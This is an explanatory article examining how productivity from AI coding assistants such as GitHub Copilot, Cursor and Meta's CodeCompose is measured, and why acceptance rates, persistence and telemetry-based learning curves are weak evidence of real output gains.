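# Productivity evidence from AI coding assistants: acceptance rates, learning curves and the limits of usage data

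## How coding assistants work and what counts as productivity

AI coding assistants help people write software using large language models, which also power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best known is GitHub Copilot, from the Microsoft-owned site where millions of programmers store and share their code. Copilot started as an autocomplete tool, but it now also answers questions in a chat window and carries out whole tasks by itself. Competitors such as Cursor and Claude Code do much the same. More than 20 million developers were using Copilot by October 2025, according to GitHub's blog post *Copilot*.

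Employers buy coding assistants hoping that their programmers will get more done, and researchers have spent several years studying whether they do. Results range from large time savings to slower work. Some of this variation reflects real differences in people, tasks and tools, but a fair amount comes from what each study chose to count. Vendors in particular tend to count whatever the tool already logs, which depends on how the tool works.

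### From keystroke to grey text

In an example from GitHub's documentation, a programmer types `class Test` in a Java file, and the body of a class appears after the cursor in grey. This grey text is called a suggestion, or completion. Pressing Tab inserts it into the file, and typing something else dismisses it.

As the programmer types, without waiting for a pause, the plugin uses a rule of thumb to judge whether a suggestion would make sense at each point; in the middle of a word, it would not. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study by GitHub's own staff, calls each suitable point an "opportunity". The next steps became public in November 2025, when the team behind VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, released the source code for this feature. According to VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), the extension first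 checks whether the programmer is typing out the suggestion already on the screen and, if so, keeps showing it. If not, it looks for a stored suggestion that still fits. If there is none, it looks for a request from the previous keystroke that the model is still processing.

The extension writes a new prompt only when all three checks find nothing. It gathers the code around the cursor, adds pieces of other open files and of the wider project, and sends all of this to a model on a remote server. It then adjusts the model's answer to match the file's indentation and syntax, and decides whether to show one line or several. GitHub's *Application card* for the feature describes one filter that blocks harmful or insecure code and another that blocks or labels suggestions matching publicly available code, depending on the user's settings. If the programmer has already moved on, the extension drops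 the request and shows nothing.

All this has to happen faster than a person types. QCon's *Speaker* page for David Cheney, who led work on the servers that relay Copilot's requests, gave their average response time as under 200 milliseconds in November 2024, with hundreds of millions of requests a day.

The programmer then accepts the suggestion, accepts part of it, or keeps typing. Newer versions also offer what VS Code calls next edit suggestions, which propose a change elsewhere in the file based on the edits just made. In both cases, suggested code enters the file only if the programmer accepts it.

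Usage telemetry means the events that a tool logs automatically. Copilot records one suggestion shown when the grey class body appears, and one accepted when the programmer presses Tab. The acceptance rate is the number accepted divided by the number shown. Many of the steps above happen before Copilot records a suggestion as shown. If an engineer at GitHub makes the plugin show suggestions less readily, the number shown will change, and so will the rate, even though programmers work exactly as before.

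### Chat and agents

In chat, the programmer types a question or an instruction, the extension combines it with material such as open files, and the model returns an answer that may mix explanation with several separate blocks of code. According to Microsoft (2025), each chat message makes at least one request to the model, while inline suggestions generate a stream of small background requests.

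A programmer might insert a block of code from an assistant's answer with a button, copy it, retype the useful half, or read the explanation and write something else. GitHub's definition of acceptance is somewhat arbitrary. It includes clicking the Copy button, but not selecting the same code and pressing Ctrl+C. An explanation does not count as an acceptance, even if it saves the programmer an hour of reading. Each block of code in an answer counts as a separate item generated, so one prompt can produce several.

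With coding agents, the decision point largely disappears. An agent carries out a whole task, editing files and running commands as it goes. Copilot has two kinds of agent. "Agent mode" works inside the editor, on the programmer's own copy of the code, while the "cloud agent" works in the background on GitHub's servers. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a cloud session goes roughly as follows. The programmer assigns the agent an issue, which is a written description of a bug or a wanted feature. The agent sets up a temporary environment, explores the code, makes changes and runs the project's automated tests. It then opens a pull request and asks the programmer to review it.

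A pull request is a proposed code change submitted for review before it is added to a project. For example, a programmer might submit a fix for a login timeout that changes three files, and a colleague can approve it, send it back or close it. Programmers used pull requests long before AI, and they are important to the evidence because they are the one unit of work that both people and agents produce. According to GitHub, Copilot's agent was contributing to roughly 1.2 million pull requests a month by October 2025.

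GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics*, a guide for companies that want to read their own telemetry, states that agents do not follow a "suggest then accept" flow. Its illustrative record has 345 agent edits, 2,342 lines added, 947 lines deleted and zero acceptances, because agent edits go straight into the files. An analyst who calculated an acceptance rate from that record would get 0%, even though the agent had added over two thousand lines. Suggestion counts can also mislead. Until an update in July 2026, the version of Copilot that runs in a text terminal always reported zero suggested lines, according to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026). A company that moved its staff to the terminal would therefore have seen its suggestion counts fall even if the staff used Copilot as much as before.

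### Why output per hour is hard to measure

Economists first define productivity as output divided by hours worked. This definition works for a bakery but is difficult to apply to software, because software output is hard to measure.

Lines of code are the oldest candidate for measuring productivity. But a programmer who replaces 400 tangled lines with 50 clear ones has improved the product while producing a net total of minus 350 lines. The number of commits, the batches of changes that programmers save to a project's history, depends heavily on habit, since some people save every ten minutes and others once a day. Pull requests are easy to multiply by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, though they seem more reliable than commits because somebody has to review them. Copilot's cloud agent encourages this splitting because it opens exactly one pull request per task and stops after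 59 minutes, and GitHub advises users to break bigger jobs into smaller tasks. A team that follows this sensible advice will open more pull requests for the same software.

The standard statement of the problem predates the current tools. In *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021), Forsgren, Storey and colleagues argued that activity can rise for different reasons. A rise may reflect better tools or people working late to push through a badly planned project, and the count alone cannot distinguish the two. The paper also describes how loosely output is connected to value. Much of the code may be bad, good code may do nothing for customers, and features that customers love may not help the business. Other useful work, such as mentoring a new colleague or talking a team out of a bad design, barely appears in activity logs.

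Forsgren and colleagues propose SPACE, an acronym for five dimensions of productivity. Satisfaction and well-being covers how people feel about their work, usually measured through surveys. Performance covers outcomes, such as whether the code reliably does what it should. Activity covers counts of commits, pull requests and reviews. Communication and collaboration includes the quality of code reviews and how long newcomers take to settle in. Efficiency and flow is about getting work done with few interruptions or delays. They recommend measuring at least three of the five, including at least one measure of people's perceptions, and choosing measures where improving one can worsen another. Adding pull requests to a dashboard that already shows commits doesn't help much, since both measure activity. To show why the mix matters, they cite the move to home working in 2020, when commits rose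 and pull requests merged faster while surveys showed some of the same workforce close to burnout.

SPACE is a checklist, though, with no rule for what to conclude when its dimensions disagree. It recommends metrics that are in tension with each other, but using it does not guarantee that they will be. Ziegler and colleagues based their survey of Copilot users on four of the dimensions, leaving out activity because telemetry measures it better than memory does. The answers on the four were so closely correlated that the researchers also averaged them into a single score. Copilot may have helped on all four dimensions, but it seems at least as likely that people who like a tool agree with every favorable statement about it.

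### 187 markers

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) systematically reviews how researchers have handled these questions. The reviewers screened several thousand papers and kept 45, of which 27 set out to study productivity and 18 studied related outcomes such as satisfaction or stress. They extracted every "marker", their word for any specific way of measuring or describing an effect, such as a stopwatch reading or a theme from interviews. After merging markers that differed only in wording, they had 187, of which the typical study used about five.

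Studies measure even time, the most popular construct, in different ways. Some timed tasks and reported seconds, minutes, hours or a percentage change. Others asked developers to rate on a scale whether they had worked faster, or coded the answer from interviews. The tasks included both exercises invented for the studies and real work. Wittig and colleagues conclude that such results can usually be compared only by direction, better or worse, so they abandoned statistical pooling of effect sizes.

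Even the direction of an effect can be unclear. Three studies in the review measured how long pull requests wait for review or approval. One found a significant increase, one a significant decrease and one no significant change. Another study found that pull requests took longer to merge but that more of them merged on time, which the review counted as one negative result and one positive.

Of 167 results from the 27 productivity studies in the tally, 63% were positive and 10% negative. The positive share was 71% for results based on developers' perceptions and 55% for those based on objective measures. Of the results that the original studies reported only as a tendency, 81% were positive, compared with 54% of those with a statistical test. This kind of vote-counting gives each result equal weight whatever its size, and samples in the corpus ranged from 5 people to 88,022. Many results are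 not independent because they came from the same papers, and Wittig and colleagues call their own significance tests exploratory. Survey wording may also explain some of the gap, since someone who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean that it made no difference or that it made matters worse. Still, the tools look better when the evidence is weaker, which is probably reason enough to give survey-based headline findings less weight.

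"30% more productive" can mean that people finished a set exercise in 30% less time, in which case they could do 43% more such exercises in an hour (1 divided by 0.7 is about 1.43). It can also mean that they merged 30% more pull requests, or that 30% was the average of their own estimates. If the 30% is time saved on writing code, and writing code takes up two fifths of the working week, the saving over the week is 12%. Ranking tools or studies by such figures makes sense only when the figures refer to the same quantity, which they mostly don't.

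### The missing comparison

To show that an assistant raised productivity, a study needs both a measure of productivity and a comparison with what the same person would have produced without the tool. Nobody can observe that output, so every study uses a substitute, and the strength of its evidence depends on how good the substitute is.

The easiest comparison is with people who use the tool less or not at all. This comparison can be distorted by a selection effect, which arises when the people or tasks in one group differ from those in the other. If the most motivated programmers sign up first, users will produce more than non-users even if the tool has no effect.

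GitHub Copilot's dashboard for managers shows an "adoption multiplier", which is the number of pull requests merged per "engaged" user divided by the number merged per "passive" user. If engaged users average 20 a month and passive users 10, the multiplier is 2. GitHub presents this as a guide to "the potential lift that becoming a more engaged user can provide", but the multiplier can't show that. Anyone active on fewer than two days in the past 28 counts as passive, including people who were on leave for most of the month or who spend their days in meetings, and who would have merged little anyway. The passive group also includes regular users of chat who never apply its code edits, so it isn't a group without AI. A worse problem is that having Copilot automatically assigned to review one's pull request counts towards being engaged. On a project with automatic review switched on, it seems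 a person could become an engaged user just by opening pull requests, and the multiplier would then count that activity as an effect of Copilot.

A better substitute is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people who adopted the tool with the change over the same period among people who did not. Suppose adopters go from 10 pull requests a month to 14 while non-adopters go from 8 to 10. The adopters gained 4 and the non-adopters gained 2, so the estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 pull requests a month. The adopters' higher starting point does not affect the estimate because the method compares only changes. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody adopted the tool. If people tend to adopt it just as a busy new project begins, that assumption fails and the estimate wrongly includes the project's effect.

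A randomised trial removes that worry by assigning the tool at random. If researchers toss a coin for each of 100 programmers and give a licence to those who get heads, the two groups will otherwise differ only by chance, which statistics can account for. Researchers can also toss the coin for each task, so that one person does some jobs with AI and others without. This is about as close as anyone can get to comparing a person who has the tool with the same person without it. But trials cost more and tend to be small, and people who receive a licence may not use it. Randomisation also doesn't fix a poor choice of measure. A flawless trial that counts pull requests estimates the tool's effect on pull requests, but doesn't show whether anyone got more useful software.

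## What an acceptance rate measures

Acceptance rates are easy to collect because the tools already log them. People treat them as a sign of productivity largely because of a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues, who examined whether anything in Copilot's logs matched users' reports of their own productivity.

Copilot was then a free technical preview. In February and March 2022 the researchers emailed 17,420 users who had agreed to receive messages from GitHub, asking them to rate 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They could match 2,047 responses, about 12% of the number emailed, to four weeks of telemetry from the same people. They averaged each person's ratings to measure perceived productivity, which is how productive developers say they are rather than how much they produce or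 how long they take.

### From 13,085 opportunities to 241 untouched suggestions

Copilot's events form a funnel, with fewer left at each step. Ziegler and colleagues give the averages below, from which the percentages follow.

| Event | Average per user in four weeks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for a suggestion | 13,085 | |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 | 14% of opportunities |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 | 27% of those shown |
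| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 65% of those accepted |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 48% of those accepted |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 76% of those accepted |

The acceptance rate here is 26.9% (504 of 1,872 suggestions). The persistence rate is the share of accepted suggestions still in the code after a set time. At ten minutes it is 47.8% (241 of 504). The researchers also use a looser measure, fuzzy persistence, which still counts a suggestion if less than about a third of its text has been edited. By that measure the rate is 75.8% (382 of 504). If a programmer accepts a ten-line loop and renames one variable in it, the loop counts only under the fuzzy measure.

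This table supports at least three answers to how often Copilot gets things right. Programmers accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Ten minutes later, 20% of the suggestions shown were still in the code in recognisable form, and 13% were unchanged. Ten minutes is also rather early to judge, because the last two measures count a suggestion as having persisted even if a colleague reviewing the code the next day asks for it to be removed.

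The averages hide wide variation between people. The median user accepted 293 suggestions in the four weeks, and the heaviest user accepted 5,851. Dividing total acceptances by total suggestions gives heavy users more weight, while averaging each person's rate counts everyone equally. The two methods give similar results for Copilot's survey group (27% against 26%), but they can differ widely in a small team. If one person accepts 400 of 1,000 suggestions and nine colleagues each accept 10 of 100, the team's rate is 26% from the totals and 13% as an average of individual rates.

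### A correlation of 0.24

Of the measures that Ziegler and colleagues tried, the acceptance rate had the highest correlation with perceived productivity, at 0.24. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so the acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt (0.24 × 0.24 = 0.058).

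Persistence was a much weaker predictor of perceived productivity, with a correlation of 0.06 at 30 seconds and zero at ten minutes. Adding persistence to acceptance did not significantly improve the predictions. The number of characters accepted per hour, which sounds closest to an economist's idea of output, had a correlation of 0.16. The number of suggestions shown had practically no relationship with the survey answers.

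This surprised the researchers, who had built the persistence measures on the idea that a wrong suggestion wastes time both when the programmer reads it and when they delete it. Their explanation is that a flawed suggestion can be a useful template. A programmer who accepts a rough draft of a function and rewrites half of it may gain more than from a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. GitHub's *Research* (2022), the company's summary for a general audience, reports that developers did not much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point.

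*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) offers some independent support for this. It describes CodeCompose, an assistant that Meta built for its own engineers. One engineer praised its help with unfamiliar APIs, the commands through which one piece of software uses another. Even when a suggestion was wrong, the engineer wrote, "it often shows me approximately what I should pass", which was much faster than searching for examples elsewhere in the code.

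The template explanation came after the result, and more ordinary explanations also fit. A person who likes Copilot may accept suggestions more readily and also rate it higher in a survey, without using any suggestions as templates. Persistence is also a noisy measure for anyone who accepts few suggestions, since a user with four acceptances can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Cautious users can also score high while getting very little help, as a programmer who accepts only closing brackets would.

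The contrast between acceptance and persistence also depends on the denominator. The persistence rate divides surviving suggestions by accepted ones. Dividing by suggestions shown instead, the share that is mostly unchanged after 30 seconds correlates with perceived productivity at 0.23, almost exactly as strongly as acceptance does. The study found that the surviving fraction of accepted suggestions added almost no information about perceived productivity, but this gives little reason to think that keeping code is irrelevant to how productive people feel.

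GitHub describes a "stark difference" in acceptance rates when it sorts users into quarters by how useful they found Copilot. That difference is compatible with a correlation of 0.24, but "stark" makes the relationship sound stronger. If both measures followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the top quarter would have a higher acceptance rate than one from the bottom quarter about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. This relationship is strong enough to detect across thousands of people, but far too weak for a manager to judge any one of them.

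Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge most of this in their discussion, though their abstract uses "drives" to describe a correlation. They point out that a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident will probably not be more productive as a result. They also concede that perceived productivity may not match actual productivity, citing an earlier 25-person experiment in which participants liked Copilot but finished tasks no faster than with an older completion tool. They studied only one product running one model, so the relationship might differ for a tool with longer suggestions or slower responses.

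The people who answered may also not be representative. They had a slightly higher acceptance rate than Copilot's users as a whole, and the 88% of those emailed who didn't respond may well have felt less strongly about the tool. Anyone who gave up on the preview before those four weeks would have left little or no usage data to match to their answers.

Zoominfo, a company that sells business contact data, gave Copilot to more than 400 developers from September 2023. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025), written by the company's engineers, explains that the effect on productivity seemed difficult to measure after short-term use. They made the acceptance rate their main quantitative measure of success because GitHub recommended it as the better predictor of perceived productivity, even though its correlation with survey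 answers was only 0.24.

### The same name for different fractions

Between mid-November and early December 2024, Zoominfo's developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines. The rates differ because the first counts each suggestion once, whatever its length. Bakal and colleagues put the average suggestion at 2.8 lines, so 100 suggestions contain about 280 lines. Developers would accept 33 of those suggestions but only 56 of the lines, or about 1.7 lines per acceptance. They were evidently taking the shorter suggestions, or parts of longer ones. Zoominfo counts a partial acceptance as a whole one, even if the developer keeps only the first line of ten.

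The denominator varies even more between companies. At Meta, Murali and colleagues found an acceptance rate of 22% after the company rolled out CodeCompose in the spring of 2023, based on 4.5 million suggestions to 16,000 engineers. They counted only suggestions that stayed on the screen for at least 750 milliseconds, to give engineers time to read them. This is sensible, but it almost certainly raises the rate, since few people accept a suggestion that vanishes in half a second. Suppose that for every 100 suggestions Meta counted, another 40 disappeared too soon to count and nobody accepted them. Including those would lower the rate to 22 out of 140, or 16%. The event definitions behind Copilot's 27% include no such minimum. CodeCompose also stopped at the end of a line, while Copilot could suggest several lines at once. Murali and colleagues call their result comparable to GitHub's, but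 that is true only very roughly.

An older Microsoft tool, IntelliCode Compose, had an acceptance rate of only 10% in its trials, according to Ziegler and colleagues, who suspect that differences in the suggestions or the interface explain the gap. *IntelliCode Compose* (2020) uses the advertising term "click-through rate" for what GitHub calls acceptance. It also notes that people tend to type a few characters past the point where they could have accepted a suggestion they want, which distorts any log that counts each keystroke as a new chance to show one.

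A stricter definition of acceptance sometimes comes with a higher rate. Ansible Lightspeed is an assistant from Red Hat and IBM for Ansible, a specialised language that administrators use to configure computers. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "strong acceptance rate", which counts an accepted suggestion only if the user then edits less than half of it and leaves its critical parts unchanged. By this measure, users accepted 49% of suggestions between April 2023 and May 2024, although the average suggestion was six lines long. The rate is probably high because Lightspeed suggests code only after the user writes a plain description of the task, such as setting up a network device, and presses Enter. Copilot, by contrast, offers suggestions without being asked, often while the user is in the middle of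 a line.

Acceptance rates in recent deployments vary just as widely. *Full Line Code Completion* (2024) reports about 38% for Python with a tool that runs on the programmer's own computer and is made by JetBrains, a code editor company. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30% for JetBrains's cloud-based tool. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 113 developers at a large technology company to train a model that predicts acceptance. The paper does not state an overall rate, but its accuracy figures imply that developers accepted only about one in ten suggestions in the final fifth of the data.

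Two acceptance rates are comparable when the same kind of user is doing the same kind of work and the tool counts suggestions in the same way, which in practice usually means a test inside one company. Acceptance also varies with the programming language and even the time of day, so the figures above do not show that Lightspeed is five times as good as the assistant that Jiang and colleagues studied.

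### Raising the rate without adding code

Even inside one company, the people who build the tool can change its acceptance rate without changing how much it helps. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of cutting suggestions in half. Suppose Copilot shows 100 suggestions and a programmer accepts 27 of them. The tool is then changed to offer the first half of each suggestion, and the second half only if the programmer accepts the first. The 27 acceptances become 54, but the rejections stay at 73, because a programmer who rejects a first half never sees the second. The acceptance rate rises from 27% to 43% (54 of 127), although the programmer ends up with the same code and has to press Tab twice as often to get it.

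A model trained to predict acceptance can favour short suggestions without any engineer intending it. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2024), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues used the accept and reject decisions of Microsoft programmers to train a model to predict which suggestions people would accept. They then gave it correct solutions to 164 short Python problems, cut off at every possible point, and checked which version it rated most likely to be accepted. Ideally, this would have been the whole solution. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the answer, the top-rated version ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of one). The bias did not appear when the prompt contained only a description of the problem. Mozannar and colleagues also caution that their training data came entirely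 from Copilot, whose suggestions may already have been short. But the bias makes sense, because the first line of an answer is more likely to be right than the whole answer.

GitHub optimised the original Copilot "for the highest acceptance rate possible", according to its October 2025 blog post *The road to better completions*. The team later realised that this could favour a high volume of simple, short suggestions, and users said the result did not reflect what they needed. GitHub's own researchers had warned in 2022 against using acceptance as the sole criterion of quality.

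The team responded by adding other targets, mainly accepted-and-retained characters, which counts the text from accepted suggestions that stays in the code. Splitting suggestions does not change this measure. If each of the 27 accepted suggestions is 50 characters long and stays in the code, the total is 1,350 characters whether they are shown whole or in halves. GitHub reports that its new model raised accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But counting characters has the opposite weakness, because it rewards length. Early in the model's training, completions became too long and full of comments, so the team penalized unnecessary comments.

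A more respectable way to raise the acceptance rate is to hide suggestions that the programmer would probably reject, and vendors now do this routinely. GitHub released three new models for Copilot's next edit suggestions in 2025 and published how each compared with the one it replaced. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives the same comparison for a September 2025 update to Cursor. Neither company gives the change in the number of accepted suggestions, but it can be estimated by multiplying the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate. With GitHub's November release, Copilot showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and the acceptance rate rose 26.5%, so the number accepted fell by about 4% (0.755 × 1.265 = 0.955).

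| Release | Change in suggestions shown | Change in acceptance rate | Implied change in accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |

The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but was the only one that led programmers to accept many more suggestions. Getting the same number of useful edits with a fifth fewer interruptions is still an improvement, and GitHub made the May change because users had complained of too many suggestions. But it would be badly wrong to read the November figure as 26.5% more help from the tool.

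Cursor's acceptance rate depends partly on the threshold its engineers choose for showing suggestions. Jackson and colleagues explain their training method with a simplified scoring rule in which the model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. The model therefore scores best by showing a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. If an engineer changed the rule to require 50%, the tool would show fewer suggestions and have a higher acceptance rate, even though the model was no better at programming. Cursor's actual rule is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size.

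De Moor and colleagues tested the trade-off by randomly dividing JetBrains users into groups. They compared the acceptance rate with JetBrains' preferred measure, the share of all code that came from completions. Adding a filter that hid weak suggestions raised the acceptance rate by between 33% and 48%, depending on the language, while the share of code from completions fell by 10% to 14%. With about 640 users across three languages, the falls were not statistically significant. A larger test with some 3,500 users looked at a different component, which decides whether to request a suggestion. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7% and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%, both statistically significant. These effects are small, but they point in opposite directions, so a company could report either one as the result.

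Before-and-after comparisons need more suspicion. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that uses signs such as typing speed to withhold suggestions when the developer seems unlikely to accept them. In a research centre where nine developers used the tool regularly, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2% while the filter blocked about 35% of requests. Blocking alone cannot explain the whole rise. Even if the filter never blocked a suggestion the developer wanted, every 100 requests would yield 18.4 acceptances out of 65 suggestions shown, or 28%. Something else must have changed between the two periods. Perhaps developers paid more attention to suggestions once there were fewer of them, or were doing different work.

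### Reading, repair and code that was coming anyway

Mozannar and colleagues also set out what one would need to know to tell whether a suggestion saves time. Without a suggestion, the programmer spends some time writing the code. With one, the programmer first spends time reading it, then either accepts and edits it or rejects it and writes the code after all. Leaving aside any wait for the suggestion to appear, the expected time with a suggestion is:

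reading time + (chance of accepting × editing time) + (chance of rejecting × writing time)

A tool with a 27% acceptance rate can either save time or waste it. Suppose a piece of code takes 30 seconds to write, a suggestion takes 4 seconds to read, and an accepted suggestion needs 10 seconds of editing. The expected time is then 4 + 0.27 × 10 + 0.73 × 30, or 28.6 seconds, so the suggestion saves 1.4 seconds on average. If reading takes 6 seconds instead of 4, the total becomes 30.6 seconds and the tool slows the programmer down. If reading stays at 4 seconds but editing takes 20, the total is 31.3 seconds.

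The break-even acceptance rate is the reading time divided by the difference between writing time and editing time. In the original example that is 4 / (30 − 10), or 20%. For a short line that takes 5 seconds to type, needs no editing and takes 2 seconds to read, it is 40%. So no single acceptance rate is good in general. A tool that drafts long functions could be worth having at 20%, while one that finishes short lines could be a nuisance at 35%.

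Logs can be used to estimate the chance that a programmer will accept a suggestion, but they are poor for estimating other quantities, such as reading time. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict how long people would spend reading a suggestion, using telemetry from 535 programmers. Their best model explained 13% of the variation, hardly better than guessing the median every time. One difficulty is that the gap between a suggestion appearing and the next keystroke may include careful reading, a look at the documentation or a break. In a smaller study by the same group, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%.

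That result suggests the rate reflects the state of the programmer as well as the quality of the code. Jiang and colleagues similarly found in their industrial logs that a developer's record of accepting suggestions over the previous week was one of the best predictors of whether they would accept the next one. Accepted and rejected suggestions did not differ appreciably in length or in similarity to the surrounding code. Some developers may simply accept suggestions more readily than others.

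Programmers may also repair accepted code long after the ten minutes that persistence measures cover. They accept a suggestion before they run it, and often before anyone else reads it, so a subtle security hole and a bug fix each count as one acceptance. A line also counts if the programmer deletes it a month later because the feature wasn't useful.

Accepted suggestions can include code the programmer would have typed anyway. Murali and colleagues report that about 8% of the code Meta's engineers entered came from accepted CodeCompose suggestions, but this does not mean that Meta got 8% more code. Of the 70 engineers who gave feedback, 11 praised CodeCompose's accuracy, many of them because it completed what they were about to type. This saved them keystrokes, but they had already worked out what to write.

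The averages from Ziegler and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much time users save by typing less. Their typical user accepted about 25,900 characters over four weeks. Typing that much at 200 characters a minute, or about 40 words, would take a little over two hours. The same user saw 1,872 suggestions, and reading them at two seconds each would take about an hour. The net saving is roughly one hour over 77 hours of using the editor, before subtracting any time spent fixing accepted code. The assumptions are crude and a slow typist would save more, but savings on this scale are far too small to explain the large productivity gains that some users report.

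If those gains are real, they must come mainly from work other than typing. Sixteen of the 70 Meta engineers said that CodeCompose helped them discover APIs or write routine code faster. One said that some library functions have up to hundreds of possible arguments, and that a suggestion supplied the right one and saved several minutes of searching. If that engineer had read the suggestion and then typed the argument by hand, the telemetry would have recorded a rejection.

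## Why acceptance rates change over time

When an acceptance rate rises over several months, the natural explanation is that programmers are learning to use the tool. The most prominent evidence for this comes from *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), whose first author was then GitHub's chief executive. The paper analyses telemetry from 934,533 Copilot users, who accepted nearly 30% of suggestions on average. Those who had used Copilot for longer accepted a larger share.

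According to ITPro's *GitHub*, a news report on the findings of Dohmke and colleagues, users accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months and 32.1% in the next three, with the rate approaching 34% in the sixth month. Dohmke and colleagues attributed the rise to developers overcoming a learning curve and coming to trust the tool. They expected plenty of further gains because the rate was still climbing after six months.

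### What the regression shows

An appendix backs up the charts with a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. The outcome is the number of suggestions a user accepted, and the fitted equation is:

acceptances = −6.60 + 0.0491 × days since first use + 0.353 × suggestions shown

If two people saw the same number of suggestions but one started 100 days earlier, the equation predicts that the earlier starter accepted about five more suggestions. With this much data, chance is not a plausible explanation for this difference.

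The regression supports the direction of the trend but doesn't give a usable estimate of its size. Over 180 days the coefficient adds up to 8.8 more acceptances, but the paper does not state what period each count covers. The average user in the survey by Ziegler and colleagues saw 1,872 suggestions in four weeks, or about 67 a day. If the regression uses daily counts, 8.8 more acceptances would raise the rate by 13 percentage points. If it uses four-week counts, the rise would be half a point. The charts show a rise of about five points. The equation also adds the same number of acceptances for everyone, whether they saw 20 suggestions or 2,000, although a person who had become better at using Copilot should gain more acceptances when they see more suggestions.

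Dohmke and colleagues add that the result holds with "individual fixed effects", which means comparing each person with their own earlier record. This is probably their best evidence for learning, because it rules out the explanation that long-standing users were keener from the start, but they don't report the coefficient. The comparison also can't separate a change in the user from a change in Copilot, because Copilot was being developed over the same period.

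The paper doesn't give dates for its data, referring only to "the time period". GitHub put Copilot on general sale in June 2022, and the paper cites web pages accessed on 23 June 2023, so any data from after the launch cover about a year at most.

Even when users' behaviour really does change, they may not have become more skilled. A programmer who accepts more suggestions by month six may have learned to write clearer comments for the model to work from, or may have stopped reading the suggestions closely. Acceptance logs can't distinguish between the two. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of students, uses attention checks to examine whether they are engaging with the suggestions. It covers only one task, and it recommends following students over several assignments because their behaviour may change. A similar study that followed professional programmers over time would test the learning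 explanation better than collecting acceptance rates for longer.

### From 30% of suggestions to $1.5 trillion

Dohmke and colleagues also use the acceptance rate to forecast an effect on the world economy. They treat 30% as a "productivity enhancement" and apply it to a projected 45 million developers in 2030, which they say gives the equivalent of 15 million extra "effective developers". They value these at $1.5 trillion, based on an estimate by the consultancy Korn Ferry that a worldwide shortage of 85.2 million skilled workers would cost $8.4 trillion by 2030, or nearly $100,000 per worker.

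The multiplication is slightly off, since 30% of 45 million is 13.5 million, which would lower the total to about $1.3 trillion. Using the acceptance rate as the starting figure is a much bigger problem. A programmer who sees 10 suggestions a day and accepts 3 has the same acceptance rate as one who sees 100 and accepts 30, so under this method both would count as producing 30% more.

The paper links the two quantities by stating that Copilot contributes about 30% of developers' code. But the share of suggestions that people accept differs from the share of code that comes from suggestions, which GitHub had put at 46% in February 2023. Like the 8% at Meta, even the correct share of code would not measure a gain in output.

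Dohmke and colleagues call their 30% conservative because other studies had found gains of 46% and 55%. Those studies are a fair reason to expect a large effect, but the acceptance rate adds no further support. The rough estimate in the previous section, based on typing alone, was a saving of one hour in 77, or 1.3%. Applying the same steps to 1.3% gives about 600,000 effective developers and $58 billion. That isn't a serious forecast either, since it leaves out any benefit other than typing. Dohmke and colleagues' total is about 25 times larger only because they start from 30% instead of 1.3%.

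### Upgrades in the same months

GitHub made several changes to Copilot during its first year on sale. GitHub reported in the February 2023 announcement that it had moved Copilot to a newer version of Codex, the OpenAI model that wrote the suggestions. Copilot had also begun to use "fill-in-the-middle" prompting, which gives the model the code after the cursor as well as the code before it. When a programmer adds a line halfway through a function, the prompt can include the end of the function.

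GitHub also added a small model to the VS Code extension to hold back suggestions that seem likely to disrupt the programmer, based partly on whether the programmer accepted the last one. GitHub credited this filter with a 4.5% reduction in unwanted suggestions and released an improved version in January 2023.

A person who started using Copilot in September 2022 would have used the older product for their first three months. Over the next three, from December to February, they would have received the improved filter and probably the new model. Their acceptance rate could easily have risen between the two periods even if they had learned nothing.

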